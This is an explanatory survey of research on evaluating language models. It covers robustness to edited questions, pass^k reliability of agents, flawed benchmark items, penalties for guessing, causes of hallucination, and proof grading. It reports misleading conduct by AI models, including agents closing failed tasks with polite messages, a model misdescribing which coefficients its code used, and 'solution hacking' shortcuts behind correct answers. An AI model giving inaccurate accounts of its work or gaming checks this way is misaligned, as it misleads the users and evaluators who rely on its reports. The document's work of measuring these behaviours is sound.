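"Variant" is 0 for an original problem and 1 for a new version, so β₁ is the effect of the edit, and u is the difficulty a problem shares with its 50 versions. In this analysis, only 8 of the 20 models had a statistically significant change, and chance alone would produce about one.

Contrary to what Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported, Długosz and colleagues also found that the new versions contained larger numbers than the originals. When they added number size to the formula, the effect of the edit was no longer significant for four of the eight models.

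The other results suggest that the eight models failed for different reasons. Phi-2's drop disappeared when the model wrote a short program and a computer did the arithmetic, so it had probably understood the problems but miscalculated. Gemma 2B, a small Google model, no longer had a significant drop when the solved examples listed the known quantities and the goal before the solution, so it may have been losing track of what each number referred to. Patterns learned from the training data remained the researchers' best explanation for only two models.

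Having a model write a program does not always help. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) found that the method that relied on code was the least robust on GSM-Symbolic. If a model translates a problem into code incorrectly, the computer will run the wrong calculation without reporting an error.

This reanalysis weakens the original conclusion but does not show that the other 12 models were unaffected. With only 100 original problems, a real drop of a few points can easily fail to reach statistical significance. Długosz and colleagues also left out the version with the irrelevant clause, which had produced the largest drops, and did not test any model with more than 30 billion parameters.

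### Why a drop does not prove a lack of reasoning

An edit can make a question harder by using larger numbers. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that switching to base 9 may also make it harder, because sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average. They did not test people, but they expect that people would also lose accuracy in base 9 under time pressure and recover it with enough time. If so, even someone who fully understands addition can lose accuracy when the base changes.

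Reddy and Karmakar's study has a similar problem. Besides the completion tasks, they had GPT-4o rewrite about 100 MMLU questions, in new words or with indirect descriptions in place of names. Average accuracy across the six models fell from 61.5% to 56.4% with new words and to 54.5% with indirect descriptions. But indirect descriptions add a step, because a model has to work out whom or what they refer to before it can answer. GPT-4o's accuracy rose by nine points on the questions it had reworded. With so few questions, changes of this size could be partly chance, or GPT-4o may have written versions that suited it.

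Edits can also make a question ambiguous. Suppose a baker sells 30 rolls in the morning and 20 in the afternoon, and four of the afternoon rolls are a day old. The baker sold 50 rolls in total. But school problems rarely include irrelevant numbers, so a reader might assume that the four old rolls should be subtracted. A model that answers 46 is wrong, but it may have reasoned from a wrong guess about what was being asked.

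A drop in accuracy is stronger evidence of recall when people, or models that cannot have seen the original, do equally well on both versions. GSM1k had both controls. Even then, the size of the drop matters. Phi-2's 6% loss, for example, is compatible with real skill at most of the problems.

### Robustness in newer models

More recent models are less sensitive to light edits. Earlier tests on GSM8K problems found large effects, including a loss of over 30% from reordering the statements in a problem. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) starts from the same 100 problems as GSM-Symbolic and applies seven kinds of edit, each at several strengths. Changes in wording and format largely did not affect the stronger models.

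The models still failed on problems with impossible premises, such as taking 15 eggs from a box of 12. The right response is to point out that the problem has no answer. A model that calculates one anyway may be applying a familiar procedure without checking whether it makes sense. It may also have learned to assume that test questions have answers, since they usually do.

In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue that robustness mostly follows from being good at a task. They tested nine open models on 100 questions from each of six datasets, which ranged from a set of film reviews to be judged positive or not to GPQA. Each question appeared in 24 versions, with changes such as paraphrases, different solved examples, random added text, or tabs instead of spaces. They counted a model as consistent on a question only if it gave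 the same answer to all 24 versions.

Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in consistency. Some connection is inevitable, because a model that is always right is also always consistent. But the models were more consistent than they would have been if their errors were independent from one version to the next. On the film reviews, they were 95% to 97% accurate and gave the same answer to all 24 versions for 81% to 94% of the reviews. With independent errors, that figure would have been between 33% and 54%.

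The researchers suggest that separate robustness tests may deserve less attention, since robustness should improve as models master a task. This is plausible for light edits and for averages over many models, but less safe to assume for a particular model. OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b differed by only one point in accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short texts, but the larger model was consistent on 78% of the questions and the smaller one on 56%.

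Consistency also doesn't show whether a model is reasoning or remembering. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues consider contamination an unlikely explanation for their results, because a model that had memorised a question should do best on the original wording, and they saw little sign of this. But this argument applies only to models that need the exact wording to recall an answer. A model that recognises a question in any wording could recall the answer all 24 times. Edits that change the correct answer would have revealed this, but the study included none.

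## Repeated answers, confidence and the causes of errors

An evaluator can also repeat a question without changing it. Language models usually pick each token partly at random, so a model can answer the same question differently each time. An average over many questions doesn't show this variation.

Imagine two models that both score 90%. The consistent model always fails the same tenth of the questions and always gets the rest right. The erratic model has a one-in-ten chance of failing on every attempt at every question. Suppose both answer each question five times:

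| | Consistent model | Erratic model |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Right on all five attempts | 90% | 59% |
| Right on most of the five | 90% | 99.1% |
| Right at least once | 90% | 99.999% |

Someone who gives the erratic model the same task every day of a five-day working week will have an error-free week 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). The consistent model will either succeed at the task every day or fail at it every day.

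A user of the consistent model can learn which questions it gets wrong and handle those another way, but asking again won't help. With the erratic model, any single answer could be wrong, but asking five times and taking the most common answer removes nearly all the errors. This takes five times as much computation and only works if the answers are easy to compare.

### Measuring success on every attempt

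The measure in the second row of the table is pass^k, the share of tasks on which a model succeeds in all k attempts. Yao and colleagues introduced it in 2024 with τ-bench, which tests agents (models that carry out tasks using software tools) in customer service. Pass^k is easy to confuse with pass@k, which requires only one success in k attempts.

If a model has attempted a task n times and succeeded c times, the usual estimate, as given in *WRIT* (2026), is

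pass^k = average over all tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n were all successful. For a task with 18 successes in 20 attempts and k = 5, it is 8,568 / 15,504, or about 0.55. With k = 1 the formula gives average accuracy.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) propose a measure of consistency that is separate from success. They average (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the model's success rate on each task. Over many attempts, the consistent model above would score 1 and the erratic one 0.64. A model that fails every task every time would also score 1, so the measure makes sense only alongside accuracy.

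### Repeated trials of current agents

Two agents with almost the same average success rate can differ greatly in how often they succeed every time. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran each model 20 times on 507 office tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or giving a bank employee access to an application. The agent edits records in a database and talks to a simulated user, who reveals some details only when asked. An attempt succeeds only if the agent makes all the required changes and no others.

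| Model | Average success | Success on all 20 attempts (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

GPT-6 Astra is much closer to the consistent model, and Kimi-K3 to the erratic one. A company could test GPT-6 Astra on its own tasks and assign the model those it always completes. Far fewer tasks would qualify with Kimi-K3. The last column is slightly too high because it is calculated by raising each task's success rate to the 20th power, so a task with 19 successes out of 20 still adds 0.36 to the total.

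Qwen3.8-27B completed 89% of the tasks at least once, so it was capable of completing far more tasks than it did on average. But retries help only if someone can tell which attempt worked, and a wrong refund may be hard to reverse. Li and colleagues found that many failed attempts ended normally after the agent had changed some records, so a polite closing message is poor evidence of success.

Coding agents vary a lot between attempts too. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), scores fell by a factor of two to three when agents had to succeed in all three attempts instead of at least one. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of data analysis in several stages, GPT-6 Astra was consistent on one group of tasks. It got each task right either every time or never, so its pass^3 (success in all three attempts) equalled its pass@3 (success in at least one). On another group, 11 of 13 agents had no task that they got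 right in all three attempts.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models and found that reliability had barely improved over 24 months of releases, although accuracy had risen. Their overall score combines consistency with how well a model handles changed conditions and whether its confidence predicts success, so it doesn't show that models got no better at succeeding repeatedly.

A single pass^k figure can also hide changes on individual tasks, because an update that fixes ten tasks and breaks ten others can leave the figure unchanged. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) therefore compares repeated runs task by task, which shows where an agent became more or less consistent.

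### Real errors behind faulty questions

To find out whether a model is reliable on easy tasks, an evaluator needs a test on which a perfect model would score 100%. Faulty questions, such as those in MMLU, make that score impossible. Developers also tend to stop using a benchmark once models reach 90% to 95%, because they assume the remaining errors come from flaws in the benchmark.

In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) checked that assumption on parts of 15 older benchmarks, including GSM8K, MMLU's high-school mathematics and three BIG-bench tasks. They gave every question to several leading models and inspected each question that any model got wrong. They corrected wrong answer keys and removed questions that were ambiguous or contradictory. One GSM8K problem, for instance, began with ten cattle stalls and later referred to twenty.

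About 5% of the GSM8K questions were faulty, roughly the same as the error rate of the best models. On SVAMP, another set of school maths problems, faulty questions caused about 75% of the models' apparent errors. On most of the benchmarks, faulty questions accounted for more than half of the apparent errors.

Almost every model still made real errors on almost every cleaned benchmark, apart from the simplest arithmetic. In one question, a person with no spoon stirs coffee with a pen, which is a bad idea because "it" gets full of ink. Most models answered that "it" was the pen rather than the coffee.

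The researchers then wrote more questions like some of the ones that models had failed, and found two patterns:

- When they asked which of two events happened second, three models named the first event more than 85% of the time. The models' own explanations sometimes stated that this event came first.
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes rounded up a division that had no remainder. In one problem, 4,422 students needed buses with six seats each. The model correctly calculated 737 and then answered 738, on the grounds that a fraction of a bus is impossible. It made this mistake in 20% of problems whose answer was a prime number, and less often when the answer had many divisors.

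An average score on the original benchmarks would not have revealed either pattern. The models date from January 2025 or earlier, so current models may not have these faults.

The method can miss a faulty question if every model agrees with the answer key. It also relies on people to decide which questions are ambiguous, but that seems to have worked well. On 100 MMLU questions that Gema and colleagues had also checked, the two groups disagreed about only one, where Gema's team had changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

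Even a clean test needs many questions. A model that fails 1.5% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting 200 questions in a row right, so a perfect score on 200 questions can't rule out a 1.5% error rate.

### Questions that do not determine their answer

Some questions don't contain enough information for any model to be sure of the answer. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, defines a "reliability ceiling" for a task:

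R* = I(X; Y) / H(Y)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the answer before anyone sees the prompt, and I(X; Y) is how much of it the prompt removes. If four answers are equally likely, H(Y) is two bits. A prompt that rules out two of them leaves one bit, so R* is 0.5. No model of any size can do better by this measure, because the missing information is not in the prompt.

Majumdar divides the gap below 1 into two parts. Adding context, such as the country in a law question, can close one part. The other part is subjective, as when people disagree about which of two poems is better, and more context won't close it.

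This sense of reliability differs from the one pass^k measures. In the example above, a model could give the same answer every time and still match the answer key only half the time. A benchmark that accepts only one answer where several are legitimate adds noise. Majumdar proves that if the accepted answer is drawn at random from the legitimate ones, the models' scores on two runs of the benchmark can't be perfectly correlated.

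The theory also limits how reliable long answers can be. If each token has at least a probability ε of taking the text irrecoverably off course, an answer of L tokens has at most an e^(−εL) chance of being acceptable. For 100 tokens and an ε of 1%, that chance is at most about 37%. The proof assumes that later text never repairs an earlier mistake, but models that check their work can make such repairs. Majumdar shows that correcting errors along the way with a checker slows the fall in reliability as answers get longer.

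### Calibration

An unreliable model is easier to use if it can tell which of its answers are doubtful. Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. To measure it, an evaluator groups the answers by stated confidence and computes

calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in group b, N is the total, and the other two terms are the group's accuracy and average confidence. Suppose a model gives 100 answers. It is 90% confident in 60 of them and gets 45 right, which is 75%. It is 60% confident in the other 40 and gets 24 right, which is exactly 60%. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09, so its confidence is off by nine points on average.

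A model can be perfectly calibrated even if its confidence scores don't show which answers are likely to be wrong. Both of the 90% models could assign 90% confidence to every answer and have a calibration error of zero. The erratic model could do no better, since its failures are random. The consistent model could in principle identify the tenth of the questions it will fail, which would be much more useful to a user. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also measure discrimination, which is how often the right answer has the higher confidence across all pairs of one right and one wrong answer.

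### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Most benchmarks don't reward a model for expressing uncertainty. A guess with probability p of being right scores p points on average, while "I don't know" scores nothing. Even a random guess at a stranger's birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores higher on average than admitting uncertainty.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that benchmarks that reward guessing are one reason why models still hallucinate, or make up plausible falsehoods. Developers choose models and training methods partly by benchmark scores, so they end up favouring models that guess. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that the researchers examined, including MMLU-Pro, BIG-Bench Hard and Humanity's Last Exam, gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit.

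The remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. Here are two invented models on 100 questions:

| | Cautious model | Guessing model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 55 | 60 |
| Wrong | 10 | 40 |
| "I don't know" | 35 | 0 |
| Points with no penalty | 55 | 60 |
| Points with a penalty of 1 | 45 | 20 |
| Points with a penalty of 3 | 25 | −60 |

The right penalty depends on how sure a model should be before it answers. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs L points and "I don't know" earns 0, the expected score for answering is

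p − (1 − p)L

This is above zero only if p is greater than L / (1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, the evaluator sets L / (1 + L) equal to t, which gives

L = t / (1 − t)

A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1 point, 75% requires 3 and 90% requires 9. The 2025 paper prints 2 for the 75% threshold, an error corrected in the later version. On a question with four options, a penalty of a third of a point reduces the average score from blind guessing to zero.

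The later version, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tests the idea on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Each model answered a question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they didn't, it abstained. The researchers scored the models by ordinary accuracy, and again with a penalty of 1 that they announced in the prompt:

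| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with self-check | Penalised score | Penalised score with self-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

With the self-check, all four models gave fewer wrong answers. It lowered every accuracy score but raised every penalised score, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. The self-check can't catch a wrong answer that the model gives twice.

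Announcing the penalty also helped by itself. With a penalty of 1 and no self-check, GPT-5 scored 0.05 when the prompt didn't mention the penalty and 0.18 when it did. But with announced penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the self-check. They would have done better by never answering, which shows they were overconfident.

### Objections to penalties

Any particular penalty for wrong answers is somewhat arbitrary, because a wrong guess about how many people a lift can carry could do far more harm than one about an acronym. Kalai and colleagues respond that evaluators should state the penalty in the prompt and test several values. A good model would then guess when there is no penalty and avoid guessing when the penalty is high.

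They concede that stating a confidence threshold makes the test less realistic, because users rarely tell a model how confident it should be. A model could follow a stated threshold perfectly and still misjudge the stakes in an ordinary conversation. The three categories of right, wrong and "I don't know" are also crude, because they leave no room for an answer like "probably 1912, but check".

A penalised score also mixes knowledge with willingness to answer. A model with a low score may know little, or it may know a lot and be overconfident. Publishing the numbers of correct, wrong and declined answers separately would avoid this and let readers choose their own penalty. Penalties also magnify the effect of errors in the answer key. With a penalty of 9, a model that answers correctly where the key is wrong scores ten points too low, instead of one point too low without the penalty.

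OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that accuracy will never reach 100%, even as models improve, because some real questions cannot be answered. A model can still avoid false answers to those questions by declining to answer.

### Finding the cause of an error

Suppose a model has to choose between Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein. The description fits both, except that the physicist did *not* formulate special relativity. The model answers "Einstein". There are at least four possible reasons, and an evaluator can distinguish them with a few extra questions:

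| Cause | Test | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Random variation | Ask the same question 20 times | Mostly right, occasionally wrong |
| Missing knowledge | Ask who formulated special relativity | Wrong or "I don't know" |
| Misreading | Ask the model to restate the condition | It leaves out "not" |
| Misapplied knowledge | All of the above | Steadily wrong on the original question, right on the others |

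Repeating the questions is the best first step, because answers to the extra questions can vary too. An error can also have more than one cause. The models that named the first event when asked for the second had the events in the right order, which suggests that they lost track of the question.

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested whether models knew a fact separately from whether they used it. They found pairs of similar scientists on Wikipedia and had Gemini write a description that fitted both scientists in each pair, plus one fact that ruled out exactly one of them. This produced 2,925 questions. For each one, they also asked two direct questions about the deciding fact. One checked whether the model could rule out the wrong scientist, and the other checked whether it knew the fact was compatible with the right one. The models had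 no web access.

The table groups each model's errors by how the model did on these two direct questions. The counts are calculated from the published percentages. "Low" and "high" refer to how much the model reasons before answering.

| Model | Errors | Both facts right | One right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 Chat | 1,089 | 600 | 468 | 21 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Reasoner | 309 | 140 | 152 | 17 |
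| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 699 | 424 | 266 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 182 | 66 | 107 | 9 |
| GPT-5.2, low | 344 | 198 | 134 | 12 |
| GPT-5.2, high | 300 | 159 | 133 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low | 73 | 57 | 16 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 92 | 74 | 18 | 0 |

Many errors happened even though the model knew both facts. Hu and colleagues emphasise that at most 5.5% of any model's errors came from knowing neither fact. That figure understates the role of missing knowledge because it leaves out errors in which the model got one of the two facts wrong. These made up more than half of the errors by Claude Sonnet 4.6 with high reasoning.

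More reasoning helped Claude most where it already knew the facts. Errors in those cases fell from 424 to 66, while other errors fell from 275 to 116. Extra reasoning can help a model recall and compare what it knows, but it can't supply a fact the model never learned.

When the researchers put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, six of the eight versions made no errors, and the worst was wrong 3.4% of the time. The models could therefore compare the facts when given them, but without the profiles they probably failed to recall the right fact when they needed it. Gemini's low error rates deserve some caution because Gemini helped write the questions.

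Hu and colleagues suggest that common associations in the training data outweigh the deciding fact. All eight versions made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, which doesn't fit the simplest form of this explanation, a preference for famous names. The association might instead be between a scientist and a particular prize or institution, but testing that would require access to the training data.

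They also wrote 500 questions about everyday situations, with the deciding detail included in the prompt. In one, the payroll office scans receipts, the toll agency needs the original for a refund, and the user asks what to give payroll. The correct answer is a copy, but one model chose the original. Gemini was wrong on 3.6% of these questions, GPT on 8.8%, Claude on 16.2% and DeepSeek on 36.4%. The models probably didn't err because they lacked facts, but these results alone don't show whether they misread the prompt or failed to apply it.

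The error counts also don't separate consistent mistakes from random slips. To tell them apart, an evaluator would have to repeat both the main question and the direct ones. A further experiment on the scientist questions partly tests this on one small model, Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers tried three detectors that look for signs of uncertainty, for example by comparing several answers to the same question. Given one wrong and one right answer, the detectors rated the wrong one as more doubtful only 53% to 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. If most of the errors had been random slips, the repeated answers would have disagreed more often and the detectors should have done much better.

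## Checking the method behind a correct answer

When a model writes out its solution, an evaluator can check each step, run the calculation on a computer, have experts grade the solution as a proof, or ask another model to judge the method. These checks assess only the written reasoning, which may differ from the process that produced the answer.

### Correct products from wrong steps

Long multiplication is easy to check because the procedure fixes every intermediate number. To multiply 49 by 7, a pupil computes 7 × 9 = 63, writes 3 and carries 6, then computes 7 × 4 = 28 and adds the 6 to get 34. The answer is 343. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, represented such calculations as graphs that link each intermediate number to the numbers it comes from. They had models write out every intermediate number and sorted the results into four groups:

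- **Fully correct:** the number is right, and so is everything that leads to it.
- **Local error:** the inputs are right, but the model computes the wrong result from them.
- **Propagation error:** the model computes correctly from a wrong input.
- **Restoration error:** the number is right, but it does not follow from the numbers before it.

If a model wrote 7 × 4 = 27 and then 27 + 6 = 34, the 34 would be a restoration error.

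Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-3 on worked solutions to smaller multiplication problems, then tested it on four-digit numbers times two-digit numbers. At least one step was wrong in 82.3% of its correct answers. They suspect memorisation, since finished products are more common in training data than the steps behind them. Models also learned partial shortcuts, such as working out the last digit of a product from only the last digits of the two numbers.

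The trained model mostly failed on products larger than those in its training data, so the 82.3% figure applies only to a minority of its answers. GPT-3 is also long obsolete. The result shows that correct answers and wrong steps can occur together, but not how often they do in current models.

In *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways...*, Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had people check the steps in five models' solutions to 300 GSM8K problems. In one format, the model had to say whether a proposed answer was true or false. When the proposed answer was true, Google's Gemma 7B was right 98% of the time, although its reasoning was correct in only 57% of those cases. When the proposed answer was false, it was right only 10% of the time, so it was mostly just agreeing. A model can also reason correctly and still choose the wrong answer. On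 multiple-choice versions whose correct option was "Something else", GPT-3.5 reasoned correctly 80% of the time but chose that option only 17% of the time.

### IneqMath: four judges for the steps

Most mathematical problems can be solved in several ways, so an evaluator can't compare a solution with one fixed list of steps. In *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025) looked for common types of flaw instead. Their benchmark, IneqMath, has 200 new problems written by medal-level competitors in the International Mathematical Olympiad. About half ask for the best constant in an inequality, such as the largest C for which a + b ≥ C√(ab) holds for all positive a and b. The others ask which of two expressions is larger, or whether they are equal.

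In the example, C is 2. A model could find this by trying a = b = 1, which gives C ≤ 2, and guessing that C is exactly 2. But that one case shows only that C can't be more than 2. It doesn't show that the inequality holds with C = 2 for all other values of a and b.

Four language models each look for one type of flaw:

- drawing a general conclusion from a few examples;
- skipping a step or leaving it unjustified;
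- rounding where the proof needs an exact value, such as using 1.414 for √2;
- making an arithmetic mistake, which the judge checks by turning the calculation into Python code.

A fifth judge checks the final answer. A solution counts towards overall accuracy only if it passes all five.

Sheng and colleagues tested 29 models, and the best, OpenAI's o3, reached an overall accuracy of 21.0%. The IneqMath leaderboard has since added other models and longer token limits:

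| Model | Token limit | Correct answer | Correct answer and no flagged flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | 10,000 | 71.5% | 6.0% |
| Grok 4 | 40,000 | 76.0% | 8.0% |
| o3 | 10,000 | 37.0% | 21.0% |
| o3 | 40,000 | 72.0% | 37.0% |
| GPT-5 | 10,000 | 36.5% | 28.0% |
| GPT-5 | 30,000 | 66.5% | 47.0% |

Grok 4 gave the most correct answers of any model on the leaderboard, but about nine in ten of them were flagged for a flaw. About three in ten of GPT-5's correct answers were flagged when it had the longer limit. The limit had a large effect on scores, so a low overall score can also result from a model reaching the limit before it finished.

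The judges seem fairly reliable. On 80 solutions that people had labelled, three of the step judges were 91% to 96% accurate, but the arithmetic judge was only 71% accurate. A single judge asked to look for every flaw at once agreed poorly with people.

A solution can be flagged for a flaw even if the model didn't guess the answer. The most common flaw, a gap in the logic, appeared in 85% of solutions on average. A model that leaves out some algebra could fail this check even if its method is sound. Because the prompt asked for rigorous steps, the overall score is a fair measure of how well models write complete proofs, though a weaker measure of how they find answers.

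### Experts and models as proof graders

Expert graders can follow an unusual argument and judge whether a gap matters. In *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), people checked solutions to 146 competition problems as an expert would. The final answer was correct for 117 of them, but the reasoning was sound for only 58. On the 31 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, 13 answers were correct and none had sound reasoning. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 gave correct final answers about equally often but differed considerably in how often their proofs were valid.

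*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) tested stronger models on 32 questions for which a weaker model's correct answers had all come from flawed solutions. Flawed solutions produced 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25. Because the researchers chose questions that had already produced this failure, the rates on ordinary questions are probably lower.

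Expert grading is slow and expensive, so researchers have tried to replace the experts with models. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted errors in solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. This gave them 48 solutions, which two experts graded from 0 to 7. To measure agreement they used quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − Σ w_ij O_ij / Σ w_ij E_ij, with w_ij = (i − j)² / 49

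O_ij is how often one grader gives i points and the other gives j, and E_ij is how often that would happen by chance. The weight w makes a four-point disagreement count 16 times as much as a one-point disagreement. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0.

The two experts reached 0.76, but none of the 14 models in the main comparison reached 0.70, even with a reference solution and a marking scheme. Without those aids, the best model scored 0.53, because it had to work out the proof as well as grade it. Some models also gave grades that were much too high, including Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2.5, which gave over two points too many on average.

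Ospanov and colleagues improved the grading by having a model write arguments for each of the eight possible grades and then choose the fairest one. The model made more attempts for the promising grades. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's agreement with the experts from about 0.45 to 0.63. The method still needs a reference solution, which rarely exists for new research.

Model graders make mistakes partly because good presentation misleads them. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), a grader without a reference solution or marking scheme gave weak proofs 1.7 points too many on average. The researchers inspected 20 cases in which these aids had changed the grade most, and 80% involved polished proofs with fundamental errors. *QEDBENCH* (2026) found that model judges tended to give some credit to coherent mathematics that had nothing to do with the problem.

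### Running the calculation

For numerical problems, an evaluator can ask the model to write a program and then run that program. Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) built AtmosCoder-Bench this way in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*. The benchmark has 436 problems from 13 textbooks, on subjects such as cloud physics and air quality. For each problem, the model writes a Python function, whose result must be within 5% of the reference answer. The reference answers come from textbooks or from three models by different developers that independently agreed, and people checked them.

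GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored highest, at 97.6%, and Qwen-2.5-72B scored lowest of the general-purpose models, at 41.1%. The researchers also made 1,730 versions with new numbers and 2,180 with new wording. No model's score changed significantly, which is evidence that the models weren't simply recalling textbook answers.

Ran and colleagues also tested models on 670 questions from an older benchmark, with and without answer options. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the correct option 94.5% of the time, but without options it computed an answer within 20% of the correct one only 61.9% of the time. Across six models, the gap was 20 to 39 points after a correction for guessing, and 12 to 27 points without the questions that had faulty answer keys.

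Running the code doesn't show whether the model chose the right method, so the researchers wrote "trap" tasks. They changed one condition in a problem so that the usual method no longer applied, and calculated in advance the wrong answer it would give. A model that returns exactly that number has probably used the usual method. In the clearest case, seven of nine model configurations returned the predicted wrong number. When a model could solve the original problem, its failure rate on the trap version ranged from 3% for the strongest configuration to 36% for the weakest.

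The code can also contradict the model's description of it. One problem, about how smoke spreads on an overcast night, specifies a set of coefficients named after Turner. According to GPT-5.5's description, its code used Turner's coefficients, but the code used a different set, named after Briggs. Someone has to read the code to find this mismatch, because the score depends only on the number the program outputs.

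### What counts as solution hacking

A solution can have no wrong steps and still avoid the ability the question was meant to test. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) call this solution hacking. By their definition, a solution is hacked if its final answer is correct but, at an essential step, the model replaces the ability being tested with a shortcut that experts would not accept as a way of exercising it. They apply three criteria:

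1. **Targeted crux.** The shortcut replaces a step that the question is meant to test. Guessing a minor intermediate value doesn't count.
2. **Capability bypass.** The shortcut avoids the ability being tested. A method isn't a hack just because it differs from the reference solution.
3. **Derivational support.** The reasoning fails to establish the answer independently, and shows only that the answer fits some of the conditions.

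In one chemistry question, the task is to identify a thallium salt that is 81% metal by mass. A model recalled thallium sulfate, checked that it is 81% thallium, and stopped. The answer is right, but the model never considered other salts such as thallium carbonate (87%) and thallium nitrate (77%). In a similar question about another metal salt, a model first used the data to derive an equation that the metal had to satisfy, then tried iron and used the equation to rule out the alternatives. Both models tested a candidate, but Ren and colleagues count only the first solution as hacked.

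An ordinary step checker is a poor detector of such shortcuts. Among solutions with correct answers, one checker passed 14.7% of those that used shortcuts and flagged 53.0% of the sound ones, often for minor errors.

### The audit of 3,528 solutions

Ren and colleagues first collected human judgements of 300 solutions by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They deliberately included a high share, 107, that a preliminary model judge had flagged. One of 21 experts with a PhD in the subject assessed each solution without seeing the judge's verdict, and later reviewed the decision. The experts judged 35.2% of the solutions to be hacked.

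The researchers used 180 of these solutions to develop an automatic panel and kept 120 to test it. The panel consists of the same three models and flags a hack by majority vote. A model never judges its own solutions, so the other two must agree before the panel flags one of them as a hack. Each judge receives the problem and the solution but not the reference answer.

They then applied the panel to 3,528 solutions that eleven models gave to contest problems and questions from Humanity's Last Exam, and to 603 solutions to easy textbook problems. The panel flagged 2.2% of the solutions to easy problems, 28.3% of those to contest problems and 37.4% of those to questions from Humanity's Last Exam.

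These rates include solutions with wrong answers, even though the definition of a shortcut requires a correct answer. The harder sets also include weaker models that were not tested on the easy set. For the newest version in each model family, shortcut rates still rose sharply with problem difficulty, from 2.2% to 16.1% and then 26.3%.

To measure the effect on benchmark scores, Ren and colleagues looked only at correct answers. Their derivation-adjusted accuracy removes the hacked ones:

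adjusted accuracy = accuracy × (1 − share of correct answers that were hacked)

GPT-5.5 answered 48.1% of the questions correctly, and the panel flagged 21.0% of those answers. Its adjusted accuracy is therefore 0.481 × 0.790, or 38.0%.

| Model | Accuracy | Hacked share of correct answers | Adjusted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
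| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 21.2% | 33.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 23.7% | 26.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

The adjustment moves GPT-5.5 from first place to third, but part of this change may come from the panel's rules. Gemini 3.1 Pro is on the panel, so both of the other judges must agree to flag one of its solutions, while any two of the three judges can flag one of GPT-5.5's. This makes Gemini's solutions harder to flag, and its lead over GPT-5.5 is only 2.4 points. Kimi-K3 isn't on the panel, so this problem doesn't affect its lead over GPT-5.5.

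### Forbidding shortcuts

If models take shortcuts only because they are convenient, forbidding them should lead the models to solve the same problems properly. Ren and colleagues tested this on the three panel models with four prompts. Each prompt discouraged shortcuts and let the model say that it could not solve the problem rigorously. Here are the results for the normal prompt, the mildest of the four and the strictest:

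| | Normal prompt | Mildest prompt | Strictest prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 41.5% | 39.8% | 33.3% |
| Hacked solutions | 22.3% | 12.6% | 6.9% |
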